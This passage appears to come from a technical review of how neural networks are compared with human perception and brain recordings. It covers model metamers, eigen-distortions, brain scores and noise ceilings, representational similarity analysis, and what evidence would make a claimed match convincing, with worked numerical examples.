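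Metamers show what a layer discards, while its responses to ordinary images may not. Suppose an image has two pixels. Unit A adds them, and unit B doubles the first. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have nearly the same brightness, so the two units respond almost identically to photographs. For the patch (0.5, 0.5), both give 1.0.

If we now start from the noise (0.1, 0.7), unit A gives 0.8. Its output doesn't depend on the difference between the pixels, and raising both by 0.1 brings it to 1.0, so its metamer is (0.2, 0.8). Unit B gives 0.2 and depends only on the first pixel, so its metamer is (0.5, 0.7).

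Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to recognise the metamers in a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They did not require a metamer to seem identical to the original, because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to the network's task. In the image experiments, participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". In the sound experiments, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from a list of 793. Guessing gives about 6% correct for images and 0.1% for words.

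### Recognition falls with depth

Metamers from the first layers of ten networks trained on labelled images closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell in later layers and was near chance in the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still labelled these metamers as accurately as the photographs. People's wrong answers for the last layers had no consistent pattern, so the metamers did not simply look like some other object. Two networks that had learned to recognise words from the output of a simulated cochlea gave the same result, and metamers from their late layers sounded like noise.

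Metamers from the last layers of four self-supervised image networks (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and IPCL) were no easier to recognise than those from networks trained with labels. Like DINO, these four are trained to respond similarly to different crops and distortions of the same photograph. Metamers from the middle layers of some of these networks were easier to recognise than those from networks trained with labels, but still hard. The experiments did not include self-supervised speech networks such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

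Feather and colleagues also tested changes to the training and design of networks:

| Change | Effect on how well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Much larger training sets | Late layers still near chance |
| Training pictures altered to reduce reliance on texture | No improvement |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late layers remained worse than photographs |
| Random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones | No comparable improvement |
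| Smoothing before the network shrinks its images | Large improvement in middle layers, little in the last |

Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change to an image that most misleads a network, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. For sound, this made metamers more recognisable when the changes were applied to the output of the simulated cochlea than when they were applied to the waveform. However, the networks that best resisted such attacks did not have the most recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between resistance to attack and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

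### What this implies for low-level features

The early layers pass the test mainly because they discard little information. For example, if a layer outputs the sum and the difference of two pixels, no other patch gives the same output as (0.5, 0.5). The same is true of a layer that outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. Both layers pass, even though the first computes a difference that acts as a small edge detector and the second has nothing like one. Feather and colleagues point out that even a model that copied its input would pass.

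Feather and colleagues found the same with a hand-built model of auditory cortex, which applies spectro-temporal filters to the output of a simulated cochlea. People fully recognised metamers from its first two stages but could not recognise words in metamers from the last stage, which keeps only each filter's average power over the whole clip. The researchers think this is because the averaging removes information that human speech recognition retains. They caution that the brain may still represent these averages, since there is good evidence that people use time-averaged statistics when they listen to other sounds.

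The steps after a network's first filters also affect which inputs it treats as the same. Many networks shrink an image by keeping only some of the values, such as every second one. A row of pixels with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, just as a uniform white row does, although a person may see the stripes clearly. This confusion of fine patterns with coarse ones, called aliasing, disappears if the network averages neighbouring pixels before shrinking, which turns the striped row into 0.5, 0.5.

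Feather and colleagues compared a version of AlexNet that used smoothing to remove aliasing with another whose first stage had noise and fixed Gabor filters modelled on V1. The two resisted adversarial attacks about equally well, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more often. Removing aliasing therefore brought the network closer to human recognition than copying the shapes of V1 filters did.

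A stricter test is whether metamers of simple low-level models look identical to the original image. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* tests two models that average over regions of the image called pooling windows, which are larger farther from the centre of gaze. One model averages brightness. The other also averages the squared outputs of filters for different orientations and scales. With small windows, metamers of both models looked identical to the original for most observers who kept their eyes on the centre, although the differences were obvious when observers looked straight at them. With large windows, the metamers looked different from the original wherever people looked.

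Window size matters because windows as small as a pixel would preserve everything, so any model would succeed. The informative measurement is the largest window at which people still see no difference.

### How networks differ from one another

Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard network. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of auditory networks, the metamers that other networks recognised more often were also easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network and not needed for the task. Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable to other networks as well, which suggests it removes some of these invariances.

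If so, matching several networks at once should give more recognisable metamers. In the two-pixel example, the only patch that matches both unit A and unit B is the original (0.5, 0.5). *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this by switching between networks every few steps while adjusting the image. With groups of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, the late-layer metamers became recognisable and natural-looking.

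Feather and colleagues also compared their results with Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual areas of monkeys. Five of the networks whose late-layer metamers people could not recognise ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th at the time. Across 26 networks, how well people recognised the metamers was not reliably related to the score for V1 or for any of the three other areas tested.

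*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) reports related differences among models fitted to the human brain. The researchers used 80 networks from 15 design families to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The typical model for V1 accounted for 48% to 59% of the explainable variation in responses, depending on the person. The researchers then made 9,000 metamers, each keeping one whole family's predicted response nearly unchanged, and tested them on the other families.

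On the study's error scale, 0 means the predicted response did not change, and 1 is the average difference between the responses to two unrelated photographs. Averaged over V1 and hV4, a later visual area, the error was 0.09 within the family used to make the metamer and 0.41 for other families. Models fitted to the same brain data can therefore differ in which image changes they predict will affect the brain's response. No people judged these metamers, so the study cannot show which family is closest to human perception.

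### Stimuli outside everyday experience

Some critics doubt that unrecognisable metamers count against a network. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published its reviews of the 2019 study. One reviewer saw no reason to expect networks trained on a single task to match all of human perception. Another thought the metamers might be unrecognisable partly because the program had matched the responses imperfectly.

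The larger study answers much of this. It tested people on the kind of task the networks had learned, and used a metamer only if the network's responses to it and to the original were more alike than its responses to randomly paired images or sounds. How closely the responses matched explained very little of the variation in how well people recognised the metamers.

The first reviewer also wondered whether a metamer made for one person's brain would look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can test this for the later stages of vision, because it would require access to all the relevant neurons. In colour vision, however, different people accept roughly the same matches, which is why the same screen works for many viewers. Feather and colleagues add that changes to training and design make a network's metamers less specific to that network, so learning to recognise things doesn't inevitably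 produce network-specific metamers.

A correct model of perception has to predict that people see these noise-like images as noise. A broader objection to using the images is that nobody meets them in everyday life. Networks have so many adjustable weights that very different ones can agree on photographs, and training on photographs does little to determine how they respond to other images. But this objection also applies to much of psychophysics. People rarely see a faint grating on a blank screen or hear speech sped up and broken by silences, yet researchers have learned much of what they know about human channels and cues from such stimuli. If a network agrees with people only on natural inputs, it cannot replace them in these experiments.

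Feather and colleagues acknowledge that networks resemble people in many judgements of natural images and sounds. A metamer failure, where inputs that seem the same to a network don't seem the same to people, doesn't invalidate those results, so the objection is stronger against a narrower conclusion.

Requiring metamers to look natural does not solve the problem. When Feather and colleagues made the program favour smooth images, people recognised the metamers more often, but still less often than metamers from adversarially trained networks. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) passes DINOv2 features to an image generator. The generator adds learned information about what scenes look like, so a natural-looking result does not show that DINOv2 and people are insensitive to the same differences.

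The search method also affects what researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images made by changing the original as much as possible while preserving the response under study. In the late layers of standard networks, these images differed more from the original than metamers did, yet other networks recognised them far more often. Noise-like metamers therefore show only some of the changes a network ignores. They are still evidence against the network as a model of human perception, because a network that ignored only what people ignore would have no unrecognisable metamers.

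### The most and least visible distortions

Metamers can differ greatly from the original. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested very small changes instead. These suit low-level features better because an early layer that discards almost nothing can still be much more sensitive to some changes than to others. They calculated which small changes to a photograph a model responds to most and least, then measured how strong each must be for people to notice it.

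For a model f whose responses carry random noise of constant strength, the calculation uses the Fisher information matrix

J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

where ∂f/∂x lists how much each response changes when each pixel changes. The eigenvectors of J are particular patterns of change to the image, and the eigenvalue λ of each gives the squared strength of the model's response to it. The predicted threshold for noticing a pattern is proportional to 1/√λ. Suppose a model of two pixels responds with a strength of 10 when both brighten together and 2 when one brightens and the other darkens by the same amount. The eigenvalues are 100 and 4, so people should need a change √(100/4), or 5, times as large to notice the second pattern.

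For each model, Berardino and colleagues calculated the distortions of six photographs that the model predicted would be most and least visible. On each trial, an observer saw the original and the distorted version for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The threshold was the distortion strength at which the observer was right 75% of the time. If the model has human-like sensitivity, the threshold for its "least visible" distortion should be much higher than for its "most visible" one.

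VGG16, a network trained to label photographs, matched human perception better in its early layers than in its deeper ones. The distortions that the deeper layers predicted to be least visible were generally easier for people to see than those predicted by the early layers, so the deeper layers responded little to changes that people notice.

The researchers then fitted several models to people's ratings of distorted photographs. One was an ordinary four-layer network, and another was a weighted combination of VGG16's layers. The others were based on the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. They used round centre-surround filters, and most also included local gain control.

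| Model | Local gain control | Correlation with ratings of new images |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | None | 0.86 |
| Reweighted VGG16 | None | 0.84 |
| Full relay-station model | Two stages | 0.82 |
| Simplified relay-station model | Two stages | 0.83 |
| Simpler still | One stage | 0.74 |
| Filters without gain control | None | 0.66 |

The four-layer network, which has 436,908 adjustable values, predicted the ratings better than the full relay-station model, which has 12. But all three models with gain control, including one whose correlation with the ratings was only 0.74, predicted the visibility of the distortions better than both networks and every layer of VGG16. The model with round filters but no gain control predicted visibility less well, so the filters alone don't explain the gain-control models' success. None of these relay-station models contains oriented edge filters.

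The researchers based the design of the relay-station models on physiology and fitted the remaining values to human ratings, rather than learning the filters from unlabelled images. The result therefore identifies a computation that matters in human vision, but does not show that unsupervised learning produces it. The method also tests only the two extremes for each image. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) notes that it cannot distinguish two models whose extremes are similar, even if they disagree about everything in between.

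## What evidence would show that a match is real?

Metamers and small distortions test a network against people's judgements. Many studies, including Brain-Score, instead compare networks with brain recordings. They report a brain score, which measures how well a network's activity predicts the brain's response to new images or sounds.

### Predicting brain activity

The researchers present the same stimuli to a person or animal and to the network. For each recorded point in the brain, a program finds the weights w for which a weighted sum of the network's unit activities a comes closest to the measured response:

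predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The program then keeps the weights fixed and predicts the responses to stimuli that were not used to fit them. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

A brain score is a kind of probe, because the program fits the weights to predict a brain recording instead of a label. The program can give a large weight to a unit that hardly varies and almost none to the units that account for most of the network's activity. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that a small, unrepresentative group of units can be enough to make two systems look alike. A high score is therefore evidence that the network contains information the brain region also responds to, but not that the network uses that information.

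Brain responses vary from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The best score that any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. If the repeatable part of the response has variance σₛ², the noise has variance σₙ², and the researchers average n presentations, then

noise ceiling = √( σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²/n) )

With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, the ceiling on a model's correlation is 0.5 for a single presentation and 0.89 for the average of 12. A model with a correlation of 0.4 on single presentations therefore reaches 80% of the ceiling.

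Researchers have to estimate the noise ceiling from the recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derived formulas for the common methods and tested them on simulated recordings with a known ceiling. Given enough data, the methods are reasonably accurate when one person receives the same stimuli many times under the same conditions. When each repetition is recorded from a different person, the estimates are usually too low because the methods treat real differences between brains as noise. A low estimate makes a model look better than it is, and some published models exceed their ceilings. For recordings from different people, the paper recommends reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, with a maximum of 1.

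### Comparing similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain region without fitting weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how much the patterns of activity they evoke differ, and collect the results in a table that *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls a dissimilarity matrix. They make one matrix for the network and one for the brain region, and correlate the two. *Representational geometry* points out that this removes the need to decide which unit of the network corresponds to which part of the brain.

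Two systems that respond to different features can still appear to match if those features vary together in the stimuli. In an invented example, voice onset time and starting pitch rise together across three syllables: 10 ms and 110 Hz, 35 ms and 120 Hz, and 60 ms and 130 Hz.

| Pair of syllables | Difference in voice onset time | Difference in pitch |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 25 ms | 10 Hz |
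| First and third | 50 ms | 20 Hz |
| Second and third | 25 ms | 10 Hz |

If voice onset time and pitch rose and fell in exact proportion across a set of sounds, a brain region that responded only to voice onset time and a network that responded only to pitch would have perfectly correlated similarity matrices. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show how easily high scores arise, and recommends studies that change the images in ways a theory predicts should matter.

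Low scores can mislead too. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when the stimuli have symmetries, codes that work equally well can produce different matrices. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that different dissimilarity measures point to different mechanisms, so the choice of measure also matters.

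### A native-language effect in brain scans

Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, used brain scores to test whether a speech network becomes specialised for one language. Their data came from 412 people (351 English, 33 Mandarin and 28 French speakers) who listened to about an hour of audiobooks in their own language during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen.

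The researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 600 hours of English, French or Mandarin, roughly as much speech as a young child hears while learning language. They trained another copy on 600 hours of non-speech sounds and left one copy untrained. The table gives the scores for the English recordings as a share of the noise ceiling. Heschl's gyrus contains the primary auditory cortex, and the superior temporal sulcus handles later stages of speech processing.

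| Training | Whole cortex | Superior temporal sulcus | Heschl's gyrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 21.8% | 66.9% |
| Sounds without speech | 16.4% | 26.9% | 71.0% |
| Speech in a foreign language | 17.6% | 29.1% | 73.0% |
| Speech in the listeners' language | 18.8% | 31.3% | 74.4% |
| The same speech, with phoneme labels | 18.3% | 29.8% | 74.2% |

Each step towards the listeners' own language raised the score, and training without labels did slightly better than training with them. The early layers of the network's upper part best predicted the auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted later brain areas, so the order of processing in the network also matched the order in the brain.

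Training on the listeners' native language instead of a foreign one raised the correlation, averaged over the whole cortex and all listeners, by only 0.002. The p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ shows that the difference is consistent across listeners, but with 412 people, even a very small difference can have such a low p-value.

In Heschl's gyrus, where low-level features should matter most, the untrained network reached 90% of the best trained network's score. Even random filters preserve changes in loudness, and the scanner took only one measurement every two seconds, so much of the predictable signal there may be about as simple as those changes. Measurements this slow also cannot track a cue as brief as voice onset time.

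Millet and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting each person's responses from the average of other people's. Maier and colleagues expect ceiling estimates made this way to be too low. By their rule, the score for Heschl's gyrus is between 0.21, the raw correlation, and 0.74.

### Why the scans and the listening tests disagree

In the listening tests of Millet and Dunbar, wav2vec 2.0 networks trained on as much speech as those in the brain-scanning study showed hardly any native-language effect. One reason for the difference is that everyone in the scanner heard only their own language, so the network trained on the listeners' language was also the one trained on the language of the recordings. A network trained on English may describe English recordings better, whoever is listening. The influence of native language is also clearest in people's trouble with foreign sounds, which the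 scanned people never heard. Researchers could separate the two explanations by playing the same English audiobook to English and French speakers and testing whether the French-trained network predicts the French speakers' responses better than the English-trained one does.

The two studies also measured the effect in different ways. Millet and colleagues did run an ABX test on 386 French and English speakers, and found that both people and networks were better on average at distinguishing the sounds of their own language. Millet and Dunbar compared the language groups contrast by contrast. An invented case shows why the two can diverge:

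| | English listeners' advantage over French listeners | English-trained network's advantage over French-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First English contrast | 20 points | 0 points |
| Second English contrast | 0 points | 20 points |
| Average | 10 points | 10 points |

The averages are identical, yet the network has its advantage on the contrast where the listeners have none.

The weights in a brain score can pick out a small part of the network's activity that depends on the training language, while the ABX test weights all of it equally. That part may have little to do with low-level features. When Millet and colleagues probed their networks, information about phones, words and sentences seemed to depend on the training language, but information about the spectrum did not. The brain result is reasonable evidence that wav2vec 2.0 learns something specific to a language, but weak evidence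 that it represents the language's sounds as a native listener does.

### Testing the scores when the answer is known

Nobody knows which model of the brain is right, so we can't check whether the best model gets the highest brain score. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They used six candidate networks to predict the responses of 3,000 units from each of its layers. One candidate had the same design and training images as the target, but in nearly every case different starting weights. The others included a transformer and CORnet-S, a recurrent network that passes signals through the same units repeatedly. A reliable score should always favour the candidate with the same design as the target.

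Fitted weights mostly identified the right design, but they failed for several layers of three targets. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best predictor was CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist relying on these data would have wrongly concluded that the system was recurrent. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA, ranked the right design first for every target, though some wrong candidates scored nearly as high.

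Han and colleagues then removed the target's exact design from the candidates and tested whether the scores could at least identify its general type. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers on three targets. The two types' scores did not differ significantly for 15 of the target layers under CKA and 10 under regression. These were ideal conditions, because the artificial targets had no noise.

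Very different networks had almost the same brain scores on recordings from three visual areas in monkeys, with a standard deviation below 0.03. In V1, however, networks with a first stage built to imitate V1 scored clearly better. A brain score can therefore detect V1-like features in V1, but in this case a designer had built them in. Feather and colleagues also found no reliable relation between a network's V1 score and how well people recognised its metamers.

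Photographs and pictures of objects separated the designs better than textures and noise did, even for early layers. However, there were only 135 textures and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested how often model comparison identifies the network that produced a set of answers when those answers are realistically noisy. It used linear maps to fit 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three photographs was the odd one out. Each network in turn then generated artificial answers as inconsistent as people's, and all 20 were tested on how well they predicted them. The network that had generated the answers predicted them best less than half the time with 100,000 training trials, and less than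 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

With 30 networks and the largest data set, the best-predicting network had the same kind of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) as the true network in only 73.7% of cases, so a researcher cannot safely infer from such a score whether human vision learned with or without labels. More flexible fitting improved the predictions but made the true network harder to identify. Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be better or worse for brain recordings, which they did not simulate.

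### What a convincing test needs

In a convincing test, researchers specify the direction and size of the human effect, and how much it varies between people, before anyone looks at the network. Otherwise they can choose the layer, distance measure or preprocessing that agrees best with the human data. If each comparison independently has a 5% chance of producing a spurious match, trying 12 layers gives a 46% chance of at least one. Trying five distance measures on each layer raises it to 95%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer with one set of stimuli and reporting the result for another.

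Voice onset time and pitch usually rise together in natural syllables, so the second set of stimuli has to separate the two cues, not just use new recordings. Avitan and Golan likewise recommend choosing stimuli for which the candidate models make different predictions. The results should also hold for new people, and *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* provides a method for similarity matrices that generalises to new people and new stimuli at once.

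Comparing whole distributions protects against picking the best examples. Ringach's blob-like cells were found only because the comparison covered a whole population of receptive fields. Behaviour should also be compared this way. Listeners differ in how much they rely on a cue, so a network that matches the average may still resemble no real listener, for example if the average lies between two groups.

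Controls show where a match comes from. Millet and colleagues' network reached a final score of 74.4% in Heschl's gyrus, but 66.9 of those points came from the untrained network. Learning on sounds of any kind added 4.1 points, learning on speech added 2.0 and learning on the right language added 1.4. Without these controls, the whole 74.4% would look like a result of learning from speech. A comparison with the raw input is just as important, since Cai and colleagues' baseline without an encoder did nearly as well as the best encoder at matching visible contrasts. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) counted a result only if the language model predicted new brain data better than irrelevant features of the stimuli and better than the toughest control, and no result met both conditions.

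Researchers also need to repeat the training, because Yoo found that even three runs can miss a real effect. Millet and colleagues trained one self-supervised network on each kind of sound, so their p-values account for differences between listeners but not between training runs. Because 85% of their listeners spoke English, some of the 0.002 could reflect how well the one English network happened to turn out.

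The last requirement is to change the feature and measure the response. An experimenter can edit the input, as in the tests of distorted speech, or disable part of the network, as Vieting and colleagues did when they set filters to zero. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) measures how strongly small, targeted changes to an image affect the predictions of models of the visual brain. Its title reports a match only for models trained to resist such changes, although standard models can also predict brain responses.

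### An example with *b* and *p*

Suppose an experimenter makes a series of syllables that runs from *b* to *p*, with voice onset times (VOT) from 0 to 50 ms. Each syllable comes in three versions, in which the voice starts at 110, 120 or 130 Hz. All the numbers are invented, and the listener weighs the two cues as in the earlier example of *b* and *p*. The probability of answering *p* is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where

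listener: s = 0.2 · (VOT − 25) + 0.05 · (pitch − 120)

network: s = 0.2 · (VOT − 25) + 0.4 · (pitch − 120)

The network passes three tests. It correctly classifies the natural *b* and *p* from the earlier example (s = −7 and s = 11). A probe can again recover VOT from its activity. At 120 Hz, the last term in both formulas is zero, so the network and the listener give the same answers at every step of the series, with a boundary at 25 ms.

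The fourth test changes the pitch:

| | 110 Hz | 120 Hz | 130 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's boundary | 27.5 ms | 25 ms | 22.5 ms |
| Network's boundary | 45 ms | 25 ms | 5 ms |
| Listener's *p* answers at 25 ms | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Network's *p* answers at 25 ms | 2% | 50% | 98% |

Raising the pitch from 110 to 130 Hz moves the listener's boundary by 5 ms and the network's by 40 ms. The network would pass a test that checked only whether a higher pitch favours *p*, because its boundary moves in the right direction. The experimenter has to compare the sizes of the shifts to find the mismatch.

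For a fair test, the researcher would first measure the shift in, say, 30 listeners and might find that it ranges from 2 to 9 ms. The researcher would then train ten networks from different random starting weights and count how many fall within that range. A self-supervised network does not label sounds as *b* or *p*, so the researcher has to train a classifier on its activity to do so. If this classifier is trained on natural syllables, it may rely on pitch even if the network represents VOT more strongly. The researcher should therefore train the same kind of classifier on the plain spectrogram, on an untrained network and on a network trained on music. If the speech networks and the spectrogram classifier all shift by about 5 ms, the match is real but does not depend on anything the networks learned.

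A study of sarcasm in synthetic speech compared cue weights in a similar way. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) varied three properties of the voice and estimated how much each affected the ratings of listeners and of a model:

| Cue | Weight for listeners | Weight for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow speech | 0.061 | 0.313 |
| Flat pitch | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| Loud speech | 0.285 | 0.035 |

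People relied most on loudness, while the model relied most on speaking rate. People and the model gave nearly equal weight to flat pitch, so an experiment that varied only pitch would have found excellent agreement. Across all the conditions, the model's ratings did not correlate significantly with people's.

### Which claim each kind of evidence supports

The table lists each kind of evidence, the claim it can support, and the alternative explanation a researcher would first have to rule out.

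| Evidence | Claim it supports | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A few learned filters look like recorded receptive fields | Some shapes match | The researcher chose the best examples |
| The shapes of many filters and many cells have the same distribution | The shapes match in general | Many learning rules give these shapes, or the preparation of the data does |
| A probe recovers a cue from the network | The network contains the information | The raw input gives the same result, or the probe reads a cue that varies with it |
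| The network predicts brain responses to new stimuli | The network contains information to which the brain region responds | An untrained network predicts them nearly as well |
| Similarity matrices agree | Both systems arrange these stimuli alike | Different cues vary together in the stimuli |
| The network and listeners find the same contrasts difficult | The differences that stand out in the network also stand out to people | Those contrasts are difficult in the sound itself |
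| People recognise the network's metamers | The network keeps what people need for recognition | The layer discards almost nothing |
| Editing one cue shifts the network's answers as far as people's | The network uses the cue as people do | The researcher chose the cue afterwards, or one training run was lucky |
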